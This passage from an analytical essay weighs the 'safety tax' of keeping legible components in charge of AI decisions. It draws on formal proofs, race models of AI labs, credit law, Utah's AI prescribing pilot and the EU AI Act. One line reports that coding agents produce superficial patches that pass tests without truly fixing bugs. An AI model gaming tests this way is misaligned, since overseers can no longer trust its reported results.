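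The rising baseline also makes old comparisons understate the tax. *Agentless* correctly reported in 2024 that a simple pipeline beat the open-source agents of the day. But every strong model in the 2025 comparison did better as an agent, so a developer who still relied on the 2024 result would wrongly conclude that fixed code has a negative tax in software repair.

### When a program can check the result

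Formal proof is the clearest case in which a legible component keeps decision authority over very difficult work. In a proof language such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes each step in a form that a computer can check. A relatively small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the permitted rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. An opaque model can search for the proof by any method.

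AI systems used this arrangement on some of the hardest open problems in 2026. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how much time a basic logic problem requires, and provided a machine-checked Lean proof, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, again with a Lean proof of the main result, according to GeekRadar (2026). Nobody had to restrict these models to methods that people could follow. The performance tax is limited to correct results that a model can find but can't put into Lean, though writing the formal version takes extra work and checking it takes time.

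The same method works for some software. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to take experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. In this design, a stronger opaque model doesn't raise the tax, because it makes the checker's standard easier to meet. The legible design therefore improves as the model does, while a fixed pipeline falls behind.

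Checkers also deal with two of the problems above. Errors can't build up unnoticed in a long proof, because the kernel examines every step. And repeated attempts become useful. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, independently, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that finds a valid proof 10% of the time will find one within 20 attempts 88% of the time, and a proof checker can identify it. In Foerster and colleagues' experiment, any-of-k success, the share of tasks on which at least one of k plans works, rose to about 73% with 20 plans per task. But that rate is achievable in practice only if something can identify the plan that worked and the failed plans do no damage. Sending up to 20 versions of an email until one is right fails the second condition, because the recipient also gets the wrong versions.

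A weaker checker recovers less of this benefit. Yang and colleagues' pipeline selects among the 40 patches using tests the model wrote. The 60.4% success rate is below the share of bugs with at least one correct patch, because this selection sometimes yields a wrong one. Tests written by people also have gaps, since they cover only the cases somebody thought of. *Agentic Software Engineering* reports that agents often produce superficial patches that pass the tests but aren't ready for professional use.

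A formal proof covers every case its statement describes, but people still have to choose the statement. One of Anthropic's results shows that certain single-threaded test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't show that the programs calculate the right answers. Anyone who relies on a proof therefore has to understand its statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof, and decide whether it covers what matters.

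For most open-ended work, no such checker exists. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* compares several fields. Programmers can check their work quickly and mechanically with builds, tests and error logs. Tasks on websites often have no single test of success, and a wrong click may submit a form that nobody can withdraw. In scientific research, people have to judge whether the sources are good and the reasoning holds together. In medicine and lending, the real test may be how the patient or the loan turns out, but that comes too late to prevent the mistake.

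Benchmarks can make good checkers seem more common than they are. SWEeper-Bench can score an agent automatically because its makers know which bug each program contains. A company looking for unknown bugs in its own software can't score an agent this way. It can run its existing tests to check that a proposed fix breaks nothing, but it can't use them to learn which bugs it has yet to find.

Partial checks are possible more often than complete ones. If an agent pays a company's invoices, a short program can refuse any payment that is over a limit or goes to an unknown account. That program has decision authority over the largest losses. It can't check whether the supplier did the work, so the opaque model or a person still has to decide on every payment the program doesn't refuse.

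## When would a competitor pay the tax?

A firm that cares only about profit pays the tax if the legible design saves or earns it more than the design costs. Competition can make the firm more or less likely to pay. It mostly discourages paying when being ahead is worth a lot and when others bear part of the harm from a failure.

### One firm's choice

Let T be the value a firm loses each year by using the legible design. Let Δp be the reduction in the yearly chance of a serious failure, L the part of the resulting loss that the firm itself would bear, and R any extra income or savings that the design brings from customers, insurers or regulators. The firm gains by adopting it if

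T < Δp × L + R

Suppose a bank's network makes lending decisions worth $100 million a year. A scorecard's decisions would be worth 9% less, but it would lower the chance of a $300 million loss by 2 percentage points. Switching to the scorecard would cost the bank $9 million and reduce its expected losses by $6 million, so the bank keeps the network. It would switch if R were more than $3 million.

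The $6 million saving depends on who pays for a failure. If the bank would go bankrupt after losing $150 million, its owners save only $3 million by switching. Insurance can completely remove the incentive to switch if the insurer charges the same price for both designs. An insurer that could tell the designs apart might charge $6 million less for the scorecard, which would restore the incentive.

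Suppose a failure would also cost rejected applicants $300 million that they can't recover. The scorecard would then avoid $12 million of expected harm, which is more than it costs, but the bank counts only its own $6 million. If the bank were liable for the whole $600 million, it would choose the scorecard.

Full liability can also go too far, because customers share the benefits of a better system. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when a single firm should release an AI system that may be unsafe. They find that the firm's incentives match society's only if

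(harm to others) / (firm's liability) = (benefit to customers) / (firm's profit)

The same reasoning applies to the choice of design. If borrowers gain 50 cents for every dollar the bank earns from its decisions, the scorecard costs them $4.5 million on top of the bank's $9 million. The total of $13.5 million exceeds the $12 million of avoided harm, but a bank with full liability would adopt the scorecard anyway. A bank liable for only two-thirds of the harm would save $8 million by switching, which is less than its own cost, so it would keep the network, the better outcome here.

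In practice, T is much easier to measure than Δp. The bank would decide differently if the scorecard lowered the risk by slightly more than 3 points instead of 2, but a bank that has never had such a failure can hardly tell those two reductions apart.

### Two firms

Suppose there are two such banks, and a failure at either would cost each of them $300 million, perhaps because borrowers would stop trusting automated lending. The table gives each bank's yearly payoff in millions of dollars after expected losses, with bank A's first.

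| | Bank B pays the tax | Bank B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A pays the tax | 91, 91 | 85, 94 |
| Bank A doesn't pay | 94, 85 | 88, 88 |

Each bank is $3 million better off with the network, whatever the other does. So neither pays the tax, and each gets $88 million when both could have had $91 million. Paying the tax costs a bank $9 million and saves it only $6 million, though it saves the two banks $12 million together.

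Other circumstances lead to other outcomes:

| What changes | Gain from paying if the rival pays | Gain from paying if the rival doesn't | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 | −3 | Neither |
| An insurer gives any bank with a scorecard a $5 million discount | +2 | +2 | Both |
| Some customers insist on a scorecard and bring in $5 million, which the banks offering one share | −0.5 | +2 | One |
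| Courts treat a network as negligent once a rival has shown that a scorecard works, at an expected cost of $5 million | +2 | −3 | Both or neither |

In the last case, the banks could stay stuck with two networks even though each would prefer to switch if the other did. A temporary subsidy to one of them might be enough to get both to switch.

The law could make each bank compensate the other for failures it causes. If nothing else changed, using the network would then cost a bank $12 million in expected losses, and both banks would pay the tax. But the more accurate lender may also attract business. If a bank that is alone in paying the tax loses $4 million of business to its rival, using the network is again the better choice, by $1 million, even though each bank bears all the harm it causes.

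*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these two forces in a model of three AI laboratories racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main calibration, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. A rule that bound all three laboratories and maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4%. Removing the contest for commercial leadership first closes over 90% of that gap in risk, or 69% if the risk at full speed is 25%. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the harm to rivals is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, its share is 65% in the main calibration and 44% in the lower-risk case.

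The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario, not from measurements, so the exact shares deserve little weight. The model is about speed, so it is most relevant to a legible design that takes longer to build. It still gives a reason to doubt that liability alone would make racing firms accept the delay.

### A race to build the first powerful AI

The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

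Because safety comes straight off the score, it is purely a performance tax. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is a greater chance of disaster if the team wins, which comes to ε/n because each team wins with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

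s = μ/(en)

and teams choose full safety if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

The model can be extended to a lower tax. If full safety takes k off the score instead of 1, the same steps give s = μ/(ken). With μ = 1, two fully hostile teams would choose full safety if k were at most 0.5, and five would do so if k were at most 0.2. Better methods for building legible systems could therefore end this race to the bottom without any agreement, but they would have to lower the tax a lot if there are many competitors.

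That conclusion may be too hopeful. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a related model and warns that technical safety research alone may not be enough. One reason is risk compensation, in which developers take more risk elsewhere when safety becomes easier to achieve. For example, a bank with a cheap and accurate scorecard might start lending to riskier applicants.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. The second team could draw level by choosing a safety level of s − Δ, and winning would then be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it, where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore has no reason to compete as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. A firm that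 is far ahead can use a legible design without being overtaken, but it has a reason to drop the design as its rivals catch up.

Competing states differ from competing firms mainly in their enmity. A firm might still do reasonably well if its rival succeeds first, but a hostile government might regard that outcome as almost as bad as a disaster. In the model without information, with two teams and μ = 1, lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 raises safety from 0.5 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

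The model exaggerates the stakes in most uses of legible components. In the model, a team with s = 0 is certain to cause a disaster, whereas the bank chooses between two systems that both usually work. The model is more useful for showing what increases the pressure than for predicting how much safety anyone would choose.

### Compute prices and the tax

Firms in that model are born with their capability, but real developers buy much of it in the form of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask how the price of computing affects safety. Each firm divides its computing between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s:

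- performance: p = B × X_p^β
- safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the firm avoids a disaster, and A and B measure how productive the firm is. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so with two firms, firm 1 wins with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). The size of the safety tax is θ. When θ is high, every improvement in performance makes the same level of safety harder to reach, but when it is zero or negative, better systems are no harder to make safe.

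For identical firms, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, suppose a firm doubles both kinds of spending. Its safety odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ), which is below 1 when θ is greater than α/β. The firm is then less safe despite spending twice as much on safety, because its added performance lowers the odds by more than the added safety spending raises them.

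For example, let α and β both be 0.5, so that the threshold is 1, and suppose cheaper computing lets a firm use four times as much for each purpose. Its performance doubles. If it started with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and θ is 2, its odds of avoiding disaster fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, or an 82% chance. If θ is 0.5, they rise to about 12.7:1, or a 93% chance.

The experiments on legible designs didn't measure θ, but they suggest that it varies with the kind of work. In software repair, fixed pipelines fell further behind free agents as models improved, which would fit a high θ. For machine-checked proofs, θ may be low or negative, since a stronger model can satisfy the checker more easily. Cheaper computing could therefore make a legible design harder for a competitor to use in one field and easier in another.

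Subsidies also have mixed effects. A large enough subsidy to one firm makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals practically can't compete and it can spend freely on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger by raising that firm's performance without easing the pressure to compete. If the tax is moderately high, it is better to subsidise the more productive firm, since subsidising the other would narrow the gap and push both to cut corners on safety. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving many numerical cases of the model and did not prove that they hold in general.

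The model covers performance that a firm gains through investment. In a footnote, Jensen and colleagues distinguish this from performance that depends on how the owner lets a system operate, such as whether a self-driving mode is allowed only on highways or also on city streets. They expect a safety tax in the second case. Taking decision authority away from an opaque model also restricts how a system operates, so the compute result applies more directly to the cost of developing a legible system than to the value lost by letting that system decide.

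### Holding back while watching a rival

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once, but real firms can watch their rivals and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capability goes beyond what safety knowledge supports, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

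How the firms behave depends on how quickly the danger builds up. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses until safety catches up. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, as in the last row of the table of bank outcomes. A tax that seems too high for a firm to accept while its rivals race may become acceptable once they hold back, even if the technology hasn't changed.

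The two models differ on the effect of information about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues find that disaster is least likely when nobody knows how capable anyone is. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 1, the risk is 50% without information and 67% when capabilities are public. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can't respond to each other after choosing. Fudenberg and Koh's result seems more relevant to firms that deal with each other for years.

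Firms that want to show restraint could publish the short program that holds decision authority. Rivals would also need evidence that the program really makes the decisions.

More competitors make restraint harder. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect to be worse off, on average, if anyone reaches AGI. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

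In their model, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly should cause its rivals to slow down too. Gan, however, finds that rivals slow down only partially, so one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than the same rule would if it bound everyone.

### A tax that changes with capability

In all of these models, each firm either pays or avoids a single tax. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) instead describes how the required tax changes as a technology becomes more powerful. Its tax is the required spending on safety relative to spending on capability, rather than lost performance, but firms face a similar problem in both cases.

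Some safety problems have a lasting solution. For example, once builders have fire-resistant materials, they can use them in much larger buildings at little extra cost. Computer security needs ongoing work because new systems bring new vulnerabilities. Many technologies combine the two, with a large initial research cost and a smaller ongoing cost. Cotton-Barratt therefore expects the tax to start low, because a weak technology can't do much harm, then rise to a peak and settle at a long-run level.

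Cotton-Barratt guesses that the height of the tax's peak matters most for whether people can coordinate to pay it, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts, and the tax's long-run level. The tax also has a separate curve for each level of risk that people might accept. If nobody knows how hard the problem is, these curves lie far apart, and an investment in safety that seems generous may still leave a large risk.

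For legible components, the tax seems to be near zero on much routine work and large on open-ended work. Suppose $1 million of the bank's $9 million tax comes from routine decisions worth $80 million, and $8 million comes from open-ended work worth $20 million, such as negotiating with companies in difficulty. Suppose also that a legible design would avoid $2 million of losses on routine decisions and $4 million on open-ended work. The bank would reject a legible design for everything, because the $9 million tax exceeds the $6 million of avoided losses. If it could choose separately, it would adopt one for routine decisions, where the tax is smaller than the avoided loss, and leave the opaque model in charge of open-ended work, where the tax is larger. Two-thirds of the avoidable loss would then remain.

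A survey of such banks might find that most use legible systems and pay almost nothing for them, but that would be weak evidence that they'd pay where the tax is high. The average tax can also rise without a change in either rate, if open-ended work becomes a larger share of the total. If it grows from $20 million to $60 million of the same $100 million, the cost of using a legible design for everything rises from $9 million to $24.5 million.

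That growth could be sudden, given how quickly agents have improved on the Remote Labor Index. A firm might find that its rivals sell a service it can't offer at all with legible components making the decisions. The problem would be smaller if only a few steps of the open-ended work were dangerous, since the usual competitive objection assumes a tax on every action, as *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* points out.

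### When paying is good business

Jan Leike's post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that companies in a highly competitive market can't afford significant taxes. That seems right for firms with thin margins. If the bank spends $95 million to earn its $100 million, a $9 million tax turns its $5 million profit into a $4 million loss.

But lower performance doesn't always mean lower profit. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes competing on performance, cost and date. Programs for recurring office work, for example, can perform slightly worse than an agent but be far cheaper to run. If the scorecard saved the bank $10 million in running costs, the savings would more than cover the $9 million tax, and the bank would adopt the scorecard even without considering safety.

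*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* uses the term "alignment windfalls" for choices like this, which serve the public and also benefit the company in the short term. It suggests that finding and advertising them would change what companies do. *The case for a negative alignment tax* likewise disputes that safety must impose a tax. But such savings can disappear. A bank that chose the scorecard because it was cheap loses that reason to keep it when opaque models become cheap too.

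Customers may also pay for safety directly. Jensen and colleagues give the example of driverless cars, which few people would buy unless they were safe as well as capable. For the bank, the equivalent might be a corporate client that wants to know why it was refused. Customer demand works best when customers can recognise the safer product and would suffer from a failure, so it does little for people who never chose the bank.

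Competition can even increase safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms, such as travel agencies, that build their services on one company's language model. Accidents such as bad legal advice cost these firms money. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so each firm generally spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The company that supplies the model may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit.

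Tsoy's model assumes that more safety training never makes the language model less useful, so its only cost to firms is money. It also leaves out catastrophic risks and markets where access to AI lets one firm drive out the others. Even within these limits, more competition can reduce total safety spending, because it leaves each firm with less profit to gain from being safer.

In a winner-take-all market, by contrast, even a small tax can decide who wins. Suppose two equal firms compete for a prize of $1 billion, and one accepts a 9% loss of performance. Under Jensen and colleagues' formula, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 91/191, or 47.6%, which costs it about $24 million on average. If the chances instead depend on the tenth power of performance, which makes small differences matter more, its chance falls to 28% and the average cost is about $220 million. If the better system always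 wins, even a 1% tax costs the firm $500 million on average.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experimental game based on such a race. In each round, a firm advances by 1.0 if it develops safely and by 1.5 if it doesn't. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. Unsafe choices add to a firm's risk of losing everything it has earned, including the prize.

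*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates what firms earn if they never change their choice. Two safe firms earn 59 each. A safe firm facing an unsafe one earns 5.4, while the unsafe one earns 121.6 if it avoids ruin. Two unsafe firms earn 68 each if they avoid it. When both are safe, each has a reason to become unsafe unless an unsafe firm's chance of ruin is at least 51.5%. When both are unsafe, neither has a reason to become safe unless that chance exceeds 92.1%. An unsafe firm bears all of its own risk in this game, so liability for harm to others wouldn't change its choice.

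## What do markets, laws and laboratories show about who pays?

Companies mostly accept the safety tax when a law requires it or when the more restricted design also makes their product more reliable. There is little evidence that anyone has knowingly given up much performance just to keep decisions legible. In prescribing and in at least one company's research, decision authority has moved towards the opaque model.

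Everyday use of a legible system doesn't prove that its owner is paying a safety tax. A bank may keep its scorecard because a neural network would be barely more accurate, because the law makes a network expensive to defend, because the bank fears lawsuits, or because it has always used a scorecard.

### Credit and the duty to give reasons

An American lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces this duty to Congress's 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the official interpretation of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the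 CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

A scorecard makes it easy to give reasons for refusing credit. Suppose an applicant has missed a payment in the past year, which subtracts 40 points, and has been with the same employer for less than five years, which earns nothing. The applicant scores 70 and needed 100. The bank can compare each line of the scorecard with the average for applicants who only just passed. If those applicants lost an average of 6 points for missed payments and gained 24 for employment, this applicant is 34 points behind on the first line, 24 behind on the second and 28 ahead on the remaining six combined. The notice therefore names missed payments and length of employment, and an auditor with the scorecard can repeat the calculation.

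With a network, the bank needs a second method to divide the score among the inputs. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites research in which explanations from such methods changed materially after small changes to the data or the sampling procedure. If two runs of the method give different factors, the bank can't be sure that its notice includes every principal reason. This legal risk makes the network more expensive to use, which favours the scorecard even if the network is more accurate.

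The duty still leaves room for opaque models. The CFPB doesn't require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. Nobody could predict the next decision from such a notice. Researchers are also developing ways to derive the reasons from opaque models. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) does this for boosted trees.

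European law requires a fuller explanation. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes a case that began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the person must receive a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither the algorithm itself nor a list of every computational step is enough. A bank could explain an eight-line scorecard in a paragraph, but it could also try to satisfy the court with a summary of what a network does.

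Studies disagree about how much accuracy lenders give up by using simple models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* reports that a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods found consistent gains of 3 to 5 AUC points for ensembles. For example, a scorecard with an AUC of 0.75 ranks a borrower who repays as riskier than a defaulter in 25% of pairs. An ensemble with an AUC of 0.79 does so in 21% of pairs, so the scorecard makes this mistake about 19% more often.

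*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) found a much smaller loss on data from Lending Club, an American online lender. A small interpretable model using only a few of the available facts predicted about as well as an opaque model using all of them. The tax was also small on the FICO data, at under one point. But the 2015 benchmark predates the tabular foundation models that now lead, so a lender can't assume its own tax is still small.

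### Which credit rules apply in 2026

The American rules changed in 2026, but the duty to give reasons remains. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule that took effect on 21 July makes three changes:

- It removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group.
- It narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying.
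- It adds restrictions on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

Removing the effects test weakens one reason to accept the safety tax. A lender with an opaque model may not know that some combination of inputs stands in for race, and it now faces less liability under this law if one does. Such proxies are still a concern, though. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. The example scorecard also uses length of employment, so a legible model can contain the same proxy, but a reviewer can see that line on the scorecard and ask whether it should be there.

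From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that an AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). A bank could meet all three duties with a network, but complying would probably be cheaper with the scorecard, because it has only eight facts to show and correct, while a network might use three years of bank statements.

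*Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that Better Markets, an advocacy group, criticized guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The group says the guidance ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons.

Habit explains part of the scorecard's success. Statistical credit scoring goes back to a 1941 study of instalment lending, 35 years before Congress required lenders to give reasons. The requirement therefore can't be why the field began with simple formulas, although it may have helped lenders keep them after more accurate ensembles appeared. To separate the effects of habit and the law, researchers could compare lending with decisions for which the same banks don't have to give reasons. If the banks switched to opaque models for those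 decisions but kept scorecards for loans, the law would be the more likely explanation.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In medicine, the usual starting point is a doctor who makes the decision. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The pilot lasts a year, as Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

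| Patients | What the physician does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | The physician |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | The AI |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | The AI |

So from the 101st patient on, the model has decision authority, and the physician can only correct its mistakes afterward. The list of permitted treatments is the only legible limit that remains throughout. It caps the possible harm because the model can't prescribe a dangerous drug that isn't on the list, however badly it judges a case.

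A clean record over 100 patients is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent cases, its true error rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 patients this is 3.0%, and for 500 it is 0.6%. An error rate of 3% might be tolerable for an acne cream but not for a drug that can kill if the dose is wrong. The record also depends on the physician noticing mistakes. The radiologists who used an AI tool for a second year rejected far fewer of its findings than in the first.

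Weekly sampling would be slow to reveal a problem. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and one in 100 was wrong, the sample would include a wrong one in only 18% of weeks. The first one would take five or six weeks to turn up, on average.

The service's low price gives a company a reason to want the approval stage to end. Bruce reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician's time cost $150 an hour and each approval took two minutes, one approval would cost $5, about the same as the monthly fee. The hourly rate and approval time are assumptions, but a physician's approval could easily be the most expensive part of such a cheap service.

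Regulation explains most of this arrangement. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) notes that Nolla Health needed authorization for the pilot. The review stages were part of what the state approved, so the company's accepting them doesn't show that it would pay for them voluntarily. The pilot could help measure the safety tax if physicians recorded what they would prescribe for each of the first 100 patients before seeing the AI's choice. Utah could then compare both sets of prescriptions with how the patients did.

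Utah is extending the approach to other care. It has already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two other new pilots, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes credit assessment, but it doesn't require a legible model. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, as amended in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

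- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly, with the tools and methods available
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case
- stop it safely

A bank could try to meet all five requirements with a network, an explanation tool and a trained loan officer. The third requirement expressly takes account of the interpretation tools available, which leaves room for the after-the-fact explanations that Rudin criticises. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has its own exceptions for policing and border control.

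The article therefore mostly gives people formal authority. Its warning about over-reliance implies that this might not be enough, but being aware of the danger doesn't give an officer the time or information to disagree with a network's output.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The original date for systems such as credit assessment was 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices. The regulation cites late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than lawmakers expected. The delay reduces the burden on companies for now, but it also means that companies' conduct in Europe in 2026 can't show how they respond to Article 14.

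The transition rules could encourage companies to deploy opaque systems early. If a private company's system is already in use before the relevant date, the duties will apply only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that introduces a network in November 2027 could keep using it without meeting Article 14 as long as the design does not change significantly, but would have to comply if it introduced the same network a month later. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

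### How companies restrict their agents

Companies that use agents often restrict them without being legally required to. The best evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents. Its main results are based on the 86 survey responses about systems in use or in a pilot.

In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent followed a workflow that people had defined in advance. One such agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks, but it decides by itself how to complete each step. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without such constraints, in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

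People also remain closely involved. Of the 60 survey respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. People often make the final decision too. At one company, an agent suggests fixes for problems with a live system, and an engineer carries them out.

Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately trade capability for control. Companies make this trade, which resembles a safety tax, mainly to keep their own products reliable. When respondents ranked their challenges, 38% put core technical performance (which includes reliability) first, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Companies therefore seem to be reducing failures whose costs they would bear themselves.

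Habit matters here too, because many teams adapted their workflows from existing business processes. The restrictions may also be only a small burden on them. Two-thirds of respondents could wait minutes or longer for an answer, and some interviewed teams said their agents still worked about ten times as fast as people. A pause for human approval matters much less when a person would otherwise do the whole task.

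Few teams seem to know how large their safety tax is. Only 39% of respondents compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal benchmark. Most teams that did compare still lacked the right baseline, a less restricted agent.

Pan and colleagues also found many of the survey's participants through their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as estimates for all companies. They collected the data between April and November 2025, when the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. If unreliable models were the main reason for the restrictions, companies may have since loosened them.

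A survey taken once can't show how approval changes with experience, but Anthropic's coding agent gives one indication. Its users approved almost every permission request, and the company has since made automatic checking by a model the default. That change moved many decisions from people to an opaque model, though users who had approved almost everything gave up little real authority.

### Moving choices from code to an agent

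*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that moved some decisions from code to an agent and kept others in code. AgentX improves a platform's recommendation models for videos and advertising. One of its agents reads research papers and past results and proposes experiments. Another writes the code, trains the models and reports the results.

At first, engineers fixed the order in which the proposing agent read, checked and repaired its work. They often had to code another branch for new kinds of papers and new starting models, so they eventually let the agent choose what to read and how to revise its proposals. Code still controlled permissions, budgets, output checks and delivery of the finished proposal, and people still control what the company deploys.

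A development tax prompted the change. Limits on permissions and budgets mostly avoid this tax because the same limit works whatever the agent is reading. A company can therefore keep legible control over what an agent may access and spend long after writing out each step becomes too laborious.

Giving the agent more freedom also caused new problems. It could keep reading without settling on a proposal, or reopen a broad investigation after a small comment from its reviewer, also a language model. So the engineers made it submit a complete proposal first, then fix only the issue that prevented approval. Yang and colleagues don't report performance before and after the agent got more freedom, so their account doesn't show how much the earlier fixed sequence had hurt performance.

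The researchers did test one decision that remained in code. A simple rule rotates among types of experiment, such as trying a method from a paper or combining two earlier successes, and the agent then picks a specific experiment of that type. They replayed past experiments to compare this rule with an agent that chose both the type and the experiment. On the largest collection, with 348 experiments, the best model found had an average AUC of 0.781 under the rule, 0.780 when the agent chose everything, and 0.782 with random choice.

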